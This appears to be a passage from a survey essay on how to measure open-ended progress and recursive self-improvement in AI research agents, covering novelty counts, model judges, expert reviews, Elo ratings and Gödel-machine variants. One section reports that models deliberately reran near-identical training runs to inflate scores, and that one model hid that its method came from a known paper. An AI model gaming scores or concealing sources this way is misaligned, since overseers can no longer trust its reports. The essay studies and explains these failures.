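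The laboratory could apply the same test to its 120 surviving changes by switching off each one in turn, retraining a standard model, and checking whether the result gets worse. This would take 120 training runs and would separate the useful changes from the forgotten ones. Dolson and colleagues warn that removing one site at a time misses interactions. If two changes do the same job, switching off either one alone makes no difference, so both look useless.

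### Counting problems created and solved

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) describe POET, a system that creates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. They measure its progress with ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when created, judged against every walker from the run so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. The first condition excludes courses that existing walkers can already handle, and the second excludes impossible ones.

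Suppose research agents pose 200 problems, such as training a certain model with 10% less computing power. Existing agents solve 130 of them immediately, and another 45 are never solved. The measure counts only the remaining 25, which later agents solve.

This is better than the quality check in which an agent discards every problem whose answer it can't confirm, because an unsolved problem stays on the list and a successor can still get credit for solving it. The latest totals are therefore provisional. Growth in the count can also slow for reasons other than a lack of new ideas. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it slowed a little after 30,000 iterations, which they attributed to harder courses that took longer to solve. The main weakness is that the system sets its own problems, so the count can keep rising even if none of them matters to anyone.

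### Asking a model what is new

Every count needs a rule for deciding when two results are different. A file comparison would treat a renamed variable as a new result, so some researchers use a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, to make the distinction. OMNI (2023), short for Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, uses a language model to choose interesting tasks for an agent to learn next. Although OMNI guides training and doesn't measure progress, a laboratory could count the results that such a model classifies as interesting.

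*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* does turn a model's view of novelty into a score. Its method, ASAL, takes pictures of a simulation as it runs. A vision-language model called CLIP converts the picture at time T into a list of numbers, v_T, and the inner product ⟨v_T, v_T′⟩ measures how similar two pictures are. The score is the average similarity between each picture and the most similar earlier one:

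E_T[ max over T′ < T of ⟨v_T, v_T′⟩ ]

A lower score means more novelty. If a picture has similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to three earlier ones, only the highest, 0.9, counts. A simulation that cycles through the same few pictures therefore gets a high score, even if those pictures are very different from one another.

The score covers novelty but not learnability, so a simulation can do well by jumping between unrelated forms. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows how this can happen. It adds a language model that looks at the simulation and proposes what it should turn into next. A similar score, on which higher means more novel, rose only slightly between the first and last simulations, by 0.009 ± 0.004. Research usually needs linked stages, and the paper acknowledges that its method, which jumps between distinct forms, may not suit anyone who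 wants coherent, linked stages of evolution.

Others object that such scores are black boxes. Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026), in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, offer an explicit formula. It measures how differently the parts of a system behave, and how much that difference varies as the averaging period gets longer. The score is zero if all the parts behave alike or if they differ by an amount that never changes. In three kinds of artificial world, simulations optimised for this measure scored higher than random ones. This shows that a search can raise the score, but it is weak evidence that the score tracks open-endedness. Calculating the score also requires data on how each part of the system moves from one state to the next, and a folder of research reports has no obvious equivalent to these transitions.

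Language models can read such a folder. In *TerraLingua*, a model reads the logs after each run and labels what happened according to a written scheme. The agents never see these labels, so they can't tailor their behaviour to them. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on the logs of AI agents doing research. A program checks that every passage the model quotes appears in the log. The model is asked three separate times whether an idea differs substantially from what the run has already settled, and the majority answer determines whether the idea counts as new. Because the comparison is with the agent's own run, an agent that reinvents a well-known method can get credit for a new idea.

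### Whether a system can outgrow its measure

All these measures depend on somebody's description of the system, and an open-ended system may stop fitting that description. Stepney and Beslon (2016), in *Open-Endedness*, give the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The program contains only cells, so anyone who wants to count "gliders", the patterns that people see travelling across the grid, has to add that concept to the description. A programmer could write a glider detector, but it would find only the kind of novelty the programmer had anticipated.

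Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that an open-ended system will eventually move outside any model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that make a system open-ended rather than simply try to quantify it. They still use measures in their own work. *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) describes their study of an arms race with parasites in a simulated chemistry, in which they started with a general activity measure and then added specific measures for some of the innovations they found.

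The same thing could happen in the invented laboratory if the agents stopped improving the training code in round 30 and began writing better training data instead. The count of code changes would level off while the research went on improving. Bedau and colleagues recognise this weakness in their own statistics, but reply that a major innovation often shows up indirectly in the old count. The origin of multicellular life, for instance, would have caused a burst of activity in a count of cell types. New training data might similarly require new code to load it, but the staff couldn't rely on that.

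A better reply is to use an observer that keeps learning, as Hughes and colleagues do in their definition, because it can learn about a new kind of result that nobody put on a list. But people still choose what the observer reads. An observer that reads only code would learn nothing about the new training data. If the staff also let it read the data, they would have to keep the old observer running to compare this year's scores with last year's.

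The disagreement depends partly on the word "eventually". If a measure has to work for everything a system might ever do, Stepney and Hickinbotham are probably right that no fixed measure will suffice. But a laboratory that only wants to know whether its agents made progress this year can use a fixed count, have people look for results the count misses, and add measures for those results.

### Tests on systems whose progress was known

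To validate a measure, researchers need a system whose progress they know from another source. Such systems are scarce. Channon and colleagues report Bedau's view that the field has relatively few exemplary cases of open-ended evolution.

Activity statistics have produced false positives. Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of toy models until one showed unbounded activity, and found the result so underwhelming that he proposed extending the test. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, likewise observe that the few models to pass are far less diverse and complex than nature. One cause, according to Dolson and colleagues, is that a single unchanging component keeps getting older, so it can raise mean activity forever. Using the median helps, unless more than half of the components never change, as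 might be the case in an old codebase.

MODES has the best record. Dolson and colleagues tested it on NK landscapes, where genomes of ones and zeros evolve under rules the researchers set. With 20-bit genomes, complexity rose to 20, the maximum possible, and stopped there. Ecology rose clearly only when the researchers rewarded genomes for being unusual. They also tested MODES on Avida, where small programs copy themselves and compete for space. When the programs could earn rewards for solving logic problems, complexity kept rising. Without those rewards, it rose briefly, then fell and levelled out, because shorter programs copy themselves faster. Both results agree with what researchers already knew about Avida.

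In the NK landscapes, though, only the populations with a high mutation rate were still reliably producing novelty by the end, and their complexity was lower than normal. Agents that make many random changes could likewise score well on novelty while their work gets worse. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) also criticizes some of the measures for making sense only in Avida. The NK tests suggest that this criticism is too strong, but a laboratory would still have to decide what counts as a genome and as fitness.

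The evidence for ANNECS comes from one comparison. The original POET described its courses with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, so it was bound to run out of new courses. The enhanced version drew its courses with neural networks that could grow more complex. As expected, the original's ANNECS count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced version's was still climbing at 60,000. In this case, at least, ANNECS detected that a system was running out of new problems.

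ASAL has had an easier test. Its developers scored all 262,144 automata of a certain type, and the Game of Life, long admired for its endless variety, ranked in the top 5%. That is encouraging, but the top 5% includes about 13,000 automata, and the Game of Life is only one known case.

None of these systems does AI research. The closest study, by Shi and colleagues, covers 119 records of agents working on 12 tasks in language-model training, chip design and speeding up a training run. The runs already had scores from existing benchmarks, which provided an independent measure of success. When the researchers checked the agents' claims against the logged results, only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. Counting the claims would have overstated the number of improvements by a factor of three to six.

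They also found that, on 9 of 10 tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. If new ideas and success were unrelated, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 1% of the time, although the evidence is weaker if the researchers looked at many such patterns before choosing this one. Success could also have led to the new ideas, since an agent whose first ideas worked has more to build on. They compared runs of the same task, so the result doesn't show that counting new ideas is a way to tell whether one generation of agents does better research than the last.

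## Judging whether a research result is new and worth having

Counting results doesn't show whether each one is new or worth having. A proposal to order a model's training data by the phases of the moon may well be new without being useful, and an old technique may be the most useful thing an agent could apply. Checks cost from almost nothing to thousands of dollars per result, and the cheap ones mostly test whether a result is new.

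### Comparing texts and searching for earlier work

The cheapest check counts the phrases that a new proposal shares with earlier papers. It catches copying, but an old idea in new words will pass. An embedding model does better, because it turns each text into a list of numbers, as CLIP does with pictures, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, u and v, is their cosine similarity:

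(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, then removed near-duplicates, meaning ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Only about 5% were left, or roughly 200 per topic, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Counting the raw output would have overstated the number of distinct ideas about twentyfold.

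Embedding distance is less useful for deciding whether an idea is new to the field. Changing one term in a training method may greatly change its results but barely change its description. A pointless mixture of unrelated subjects can also be far from everything in the literature.

A search for prior art looks for papers that already contain the idea. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) mention in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that a novelty measure that relies on such a collection of papers can be tested by adding the idea's own paper to the collection and seeing whether the novelty score falls. Somebody still has to decide whether the papers a search finds anticipate the idea, and developers of research agents increasingly leave that decision to a language model.

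### Model judges

Sternlicht and colleagues tested six such judges on pairs of ideas, using submissions to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In the first set of pairs, the novel ideas came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, with the opposite reviews. A second set paired the same novel ideas with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written knowing only the research area. No reviewer had assessed the generated ideas, so a computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs, mostly ones the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor didn't know the sources and chose the human idea every time.

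Small changes in the judge's instructions greatly changed its accuracy. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another only asked which idea was novel. With the second prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the pairs with generated ideas was 52.6 percentage points lower, and below 50%. The judge gave different verdicts under the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs. This is evidence of instability even if the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

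Sternlicht and colleagues also had judges compare the ideas of a stronger and a weaker model from the same family. Changing only the judges' prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A laboratory that rewrote its judge's prompt between evaluations could therefore record a large improvement in its agents' ideas when the ideas had not improved.

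Some judges did well, including Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 88.9 out of 100 on the set with generated ideas when judging one idea at a time. The score gives equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas. But a prompt that helped one judge often harmed another, so good results with one combination of model and prompt don't carry over to another. Judges that looked steady on human ideas could also become erratic on generated ones.

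Searching the literature first helped surprisingly little. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts, some judges improved and others got worse. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but rated it not novel after seeing a separate paper on each. Another correctly rated a combination of known parts as routine, then rated it novel because the five abstracts didn't contain it. A newer model with unlimited web searches still scored 11 points below Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, including one from The AI Scientist, did worse than the cheapest plain prompt.

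Model judges also make consistent errors, which averaging over repeated calls won't remove. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that models tend to avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for some originality even where there is none. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that a generated research question can be polished and appear to fill a gap in the literature but be too narrow to lead anywhere, and that models' novelty scores don't reflect this.

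Training a model judge on human ratings may help. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports the largest survey of this kind, in which 6,749 scientists rated model-written ideas based on their own papers. Standard model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a small model trained on the ratings agreed much better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, such a judge can be no better than the ratings it learns from, and the scientists were rating ideas that nobody had yet tried.

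### Expert ratings before and after execution

The first study by Si and colleagues tested expert opinion about as carefully as anyone has. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle text, $300 each to write an idea for a new prompting technique. They matched the human ideas by topic with two sets of AI-generated ideas, one chosen by an automatic ranker and the other by hand. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style, after which experts in a small test could no longer tell the human ideas from the generated ones. In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated the AI-generated ideas significantly more novel than the human ones.

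A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas were any good in practice. They randomly assigned 43 of them, 24 from the model and 19 from people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and then wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the code and papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores out of ten, for the same ideas, were:

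| Measure | Human ideas, before | Model ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterwards. The evidence that they lost their lead is stronger than the evidence that they ended up worse. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures, and stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain this, because they would have marked down both groups. With one average score per idea, none of the differences between the two groups after execution is statistically significant. Some become significant if every review counts as a separate data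 point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain it either. Reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally on faithfulness to the original ideas and on code quality. People did spend less time on the model's ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. In six of the model's projects, they also used a cheaper automatic evaluation instead of the proposed study with human raters, but leaving those projects out didn't change the conclusions.

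A more likely explanation is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results. One wrote that a proposal would be worth publishing if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative, required too many resources to run, or lacked comparisons with earlier work. Even the novelty scores of the model's ideas fell by one point, although the proposed methods had not changed.

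A novelty score given before execution is therefore partly a forecast, and in this study it was a poor one. Scores from before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the excitement scores for the model's ideas were negatively correlated. The model dates from 2024 and all the ideas were prompting techniques, so the size of the gap may be different for current agents and other research. To find out, a laboratory would have to carry out some of the ideas, including a few with low scores, because testing only the favourites wouldn't show whether the rejected ideas were just as good.

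### Finished papers

Conferences already judge finished papers by blind review, so developers sometimes submit papers written by their agents. But the reviewers' decisions are unreliable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and repeated the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers.

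Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed that they submitted three manuscripts and that one passed review. At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, at least one of the three had a 97% chance of passing, if the decisions were independent.

Kirgis and colleagues propose "shadow evaluations". They take the main question of a good paper that isn't public yet, have an agent work on it, and ask the human authors to review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

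They tried this on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. In each case, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full access to the internet. The authors rejected both of its papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They gave originality 3 and 2 out of 4, and objected mainly to badly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was very hard to understand.

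The agents did all the engineering successfully, including hundreds of experiments. From their logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures:

1. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable, and treated small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data as sufficient.
2. They responded to weaknesses in the research design without creativity. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims.
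3. They didn't abandon failing approaches and start again. The agent working on tables had ruled out all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.
4. They managed their resources badly. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers were over the page limit, and the agent working on personas stopped exploring after five hours, though it had planned 42.

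A second run of the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, had most of the same problems, which makes it less likely that they came from one model or one set of tools. The second run also managed its resources badly in a different way, using up its budget in just over two days. But two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Several of the researchers who ran the study also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published most of the material so that others can check its interpretation.

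### A hidden method with a measurable gain

A training method can be judged without reviewers if it has a measurable purpose. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), without internet access, to beat a strong existing technique. The unseen human technique in their test was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

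Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5 found no method that improved performance. Its result may understate what Anthropic's models could do, because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. For example, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average. Owen and Bye excluded gains made this way. A laboratory could prevent them by fixing the number of runs in advance and using the average score.

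Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their test, where the agents tended to give up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because their agents were writing for reviewers, whereas the agents in Owen and Bye's test were trying to raise a number. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison.

GPT-6 Astra, one of the newer models that already knew about SDPO, got the best score with a method derived from a partial version of it. Astra didn't mention the source in its write-up, and the researchers found out partly because it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". To judge whether an agent's result is new, reviewers should therefore check the agent's working notes as well as the published literature. Even the models that knew about SDPO didn't match the original paper's score, so carrying out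 ideas is difficult as well as having them.

The four designs protect against different errors. The dollar figures for the two studies by Si and colleagues are based on payments to participants and exclude computing and staff time.

| Design | Protection against a model that already knows the answer | Protection against reviewer bias | Protection against luck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review of ideas | Weak, since reviewers may not recognise a borrowed idea | Reviewers don't know the source | 49 ideas in each group, but nobody tests them | About $27,000 for 147 ideas |
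| Execution, then blind review | Weak, for the same reason | Reviewers don't know the source | Random assignment of 43 ideas | About $120,000 for 43 ideas |
| Shadow evaluation | Strong until the paper or its findings become public | Weak, since the reviewers are the human authors | Weak, with only two questions | Up to $3,000 of model use per run, plus computing and days of expert time |
| Hidden method | Strong until models train on the paper | Strong, since the score is a measured gain | Weak, with one method, and only if repeated runs are excluded | 3,000 GPU-hours per model |

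### Different but equally good answers

Shadow evaluations risk penalizing an agent for solving a problem in a way the original human researchers never considered, because the test is based on their result. The scientists surveyed by Evans preferred ideas that resembled their own, and much like reviewers in a shadow evaluation, they were judging a model's work on their own subject.

But it probably doesn't explain these two rejections. Both agents began with hypotheses close to the authors' own early ideas, and their main faults, such as concluding after a few attempts that there was no useful signal to find, would be faults in any approach. Future evaluations could reduce the risk by asking outside experts to compare the agent's paper with the human one without knowing which is which. In a separate essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team say they would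 also like to include "adversarial collaborators", people who could challenge their assumptions from within the study.

The objection is much weaker against Owen and Bye's test, because SDPO only set the target, and a completely different technique with the same gain would have earned full marks. The target may still be unfair, because the researchers chose a method that had worked, and the comparison leaves out all the human teams whose ideas failed. A single attempt by a human expert with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO.

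*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by having people attempt the same tasks. The benchmark has eight open-ended research problems, and at least two experts worked on each. The model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. The score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best expert attempt, so the model can use any method. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

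That is much better than the agents did in the shadow evaluations. Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but the tasks are also easier in one important way, because someone has already chosen the problem and how to score the answer. A human reviewer could also notice a valuable discovery that such a score would not reflect.

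## Testing whether a revised system is better, and better at making improvements

Reviewers and hidden methods are used to evaluate research results one at a time. A laboratory whose agents revise their own code also needs to know whether each new version is better than the last, and whether it is better at making further improvements. A version can easily get better at its tasks without getting better at making improvements, and testing the latter ability costs far more than testing task performance.

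### Comparing two versions fairly

To test whether a revised system is better, a laboratory needs an earlier version that still runs. The staff should keep unchanged copies of the model's weights and its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. The earlier version's original score isn't enough, because the tasks, grading or hardware may have changed since.

Both versions then attempt the same tasks on the same budget. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a fixed sum of money per task, which pays for the model's output and for running the programs it writes. Without such a limit, the autumn version could win just by spending more. Agents may stop early, so the staff should record what each version spent.

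The agents in that study see one score while they work, and a second, hidden score determines which revisions survive. Hiding the second score helps, but the highest hidden score can still overstate the quality of the version that earned it, just as the best score from ten training runs can. The final comparison therefore needs fresh tasks.

Running each finished version several times shows how much its score varies. The staff would have to restart the whole process from the spring version to learn whether the summer's revisions would succeed again. They should also test abilities nobody was trying to improve, since a revision that helps with one kind of work may harm another.

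### Ratings that rise in a circle

Some work has no natural score, and a judge can only say which of two outputs is better. The usual way to turn such verdicts into numbers is the Elo system from chess, which gives each player a rating R and predicts the chance that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out two limits of the rating system. Ratings are only relative, so adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. The system also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

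This assumption fails when versions beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the laboratory starts with a version that plays like rock, and each new version only has to beat the one before. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. If each new version wins 70% of its matches against its predecessor, its rating is about 147 points higher. After three replacements the rating has risen by about 440 points, but the laboratory is back to the version it started with. The ratings now imply that this version would beat an identical copy of itself 93% of the time.

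*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that a series of such local improvements can add up to no improvement at all. Simione and Nolfi (2019) report that when researchers evolve two populations of agents to compete against each other, the agents usually fall into a cycle of abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. They call progress local if it is against current opponents, historical if it is against old ones, and global if it is against opponents the agents have never met.

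Elo can mislead even when no agents beat each other in a circle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. From the first two results alone, Elo would predict that A beats C about 57% of the time. Adding near-copies of an agent to the pool can also distort the ratings, which matters for a laboratory whose agents produce many slightly different versions of themselves.

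The remedy is to test each new version against all the earlier ones and against something from outside. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) does both with Core War, a game in which programs try to disable one another inside a simulated computer. A language model writes each new program, which competes against the champions of all previous rounds. The resulting programs are then tested against programs that people wrote. The matches against old champions test historical progress, and those against human-written programs give some evidence of global progress. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* used an even better anchor, a program that plays perfectly on small boards, and set that program's rating to zero. AI research has no perfect player, so evaluators have to use frozen versions and human work instead.

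Judges that compare versions in pairs can produce circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can't happen with a measured quantity, such as the cost of training a standard model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circular results when language models were the judges, partly because the order of the two answers affected the verdict. When every model was compared with the same baseline, the ranking depended on which baseline was used. Comparing every pair in both orders works better, but it takes 9,000 verdicts for ten versions and 100 tasks, compared with 1,800 if nine of the versions are each compared only with the tenth.

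### An agent with no benchmark to aim at

*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) shows the need to test other abilities. In this study, an agent could change both its model and its harness. It started as Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with a very simple harness. It had ten rounds of three hours each, and whenever it produced a working new version, that version took over the next round. In the most open setting, the researchers told it to improve its capabilities without harming existing ones, but didn't name any benchmark or give it any scores.

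The agent therefore had to make its own signal. Its instructions told it to build tests, invent examples, compare candidate versions and analyse failures. A separate controller checked that each new version ran, but didn't check whether it was better. Afterwards, the researchers tested the final version on four benchmarks, with three attempts at every question. The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages:

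| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in correct answers | Size of change in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 65.2% | 73.2% | +48 of 594 | 3.0 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 53.3% | 56.7% | +3 of 90 | 0.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0% | 77.2% | −72 of 1,500 | 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 12.4% | 9.0% | −3 of 89 tasks | 0.7 |

The standard errors treat each answer as an independent draw. For Terminal-Bench, they treat each task that way, and a task counts as passed if any of the three attempts succeeds. On that basis, the gain on GPQA and the loss on SimpleQA are both too large to be chance variation in the answers, while the other two changes could easily be chance. The agent got better at science questions and worse at recalling facts, and whatever tests it had built for itself didn't prevent the loss.

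It is much less certain that the process would produce such a gain again, because the researchers ran each setting only once. They tested the open setting and three others that named a broad goal, each with three improvers (the agent itself and two stronger outside models). GPQA scores rose in seven of these twelve runs and fell in five, with changes ranging from −12.2 to +8.0 points. The runs aren't true repeats, since their goals and improvers differed, but the eight-point gain is the largest of the twelve, so it may well overstate what a typical run would achieve.

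Feedback from a benchmark didn't reliably help either. When the agent was told its target was SimpleQA and could ask for its score, it ended at 65.6%, far below its starting score. The outside models weren't consistently better than the agent at making improvements, but they also used much less of the available time. In the twelve-run comparison, the agent worked for 25 to 29 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after just over an hour.

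In the open setting, the agent accepted only one new version, which changed its harness. The best evidence of repeated improvement comes from a run aimed at better use of knowledge. The original agent changed its harness, and its SimpleQA score rose from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated agent then wrote 48 examples and trained its model on them, and SimpleQA rose to 88.0%, although GPQA fell to 53.0%. Qu and colleagues call this sustained recursive improvement. The run shows an updated system continuing the work, but the original agent might have been just as able to write the examples and train the model.

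### Putting the improver to the test

To find out, the researchers could have gone back to the version that scored 85.0% and asked both the original agent and the updated agent to improve it. This is the matched-improver test. The old improver and the new one each revise the same starting system, S, on the same budget, and the researchers compare the two products on hidden tasks. If J is the score, the second-order improvement is:

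J(new improver's revision of S) − J(old improver's revision of S)

Suppose the laboratory's agent raises its own score from 40% to 50%, and the new version then raises the score from 50% to 60%. These equal gains could occur whether or not the new version is better at making improvements. To find out, the staff have the original agent try three times to improve the 50% version, with the same budget the new version had. If it reaches 59%, 60% and 61%, the new version is no better at making improvements, because the original would have made the second gain too. If it reaches only 52%, 53% and 54%, the new version is probably better, though the staff should repeat the new version's run as well.

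Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, set two conditions for calling a process recursive. In simplified notation, I₀ is an improver before it has learned anything from earlier repairs, I₁ is the same improver afterwards, and J(I) is how well robots learn from the training procedures that improver I writes for a set of new failures. The first condition is:

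J(I₁) > J(I₀)

For the second, I₁ revises itself to make I₂. The researchers also have I₁ revised without access to what it has learned, which gives I₂′. The condition is:

J(I₂) > max{J(I₁), J(I₂′)}

Beating I₁ rules out a revision that changes nothing, and beating I₂′ shows that what the improver learned helped it improve itself. None of the robot studies in the survey isolates such a gain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly more evidence of such gains in AI as a whole. It finds that some systems become better improvers in limited settings, but it finds no evidence of reliable acceleration.

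### Gödel machines and their descendants

The Gödel machine, the classic design for a self-improving program, uses proofs instead of such tests. As Jürgen Schmidhuber described it in *Goedel Machines*, it rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help it achieve its goal. Such proofs are almost never available for real AI systems. For instance, it is hard to prove that a coding agent will do better with a new search tool.

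*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses experiments instead. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads logs of its test results, proposes a change and edits its own code to create a child. The child then takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The language model inside the agents stays the same throughout, so all the gains come from the harness.

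After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on part of SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new harness also helped a model that was not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

These are task gains, but the study also includes a control that bears on second-order improvement. In the control, the original agent made every revision, even when its descendants had improved. Progress was similar to the full system's at first but soon tapered off. This suggests that the evolved agents had become better at revising code. It is less clear that they would be better at other kinds of improvement, because both the test and the revisions involve programming. Zhang and colleagues state that they assume a better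 coding score means a better ability to self-improve.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested that assumption by looking at each version's descendants. They use the biological term "clade" for a version together with everything descended from it, and define the version's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the expected score of the best agent its clade will contain when the search ends:

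CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all a′ in the clade of a

U is an agent's score on the benchmark. Nobody knows this value while the search is still running, so they estimate it by pooling all the test results so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose versions A and B have two children each, and every agent has tried 60 tasks. A passed 30, and its children passed 27 and 24. B passed 24, and its children passed 33 and 36. A scored higher than B, but the estimate is 81/180 (45%) for A's clade and 93/180 (52%) for B's, so a search that follows this measure would favour B.

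A version's score was a weak guide to how well its descendants would perform. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the measure that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of 0.29 with the best score among a version's descendants. The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78, after the researchers removed the results most closely tied to the answer. These figures give more weight to versions with more test results. With equal weights, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.51, so the size of the clade estimate's advantage is uncertain. Each method also produced its own family tree, so the correlations describe different sets of agents.

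The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks, only two tasks more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, which solved 53.3%. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search used less than half as much processor time.

Descendants' performance has a more basic weakness as a measure of how good a system is at making improvements. It depends on the code the descendants inherit as well as on how well the system revised that code. A very good coding agent that makes useless revisions would still have good descendants, because they would be almost identical to it. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give the system something other than its own code to improve.

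### Swapping the improver

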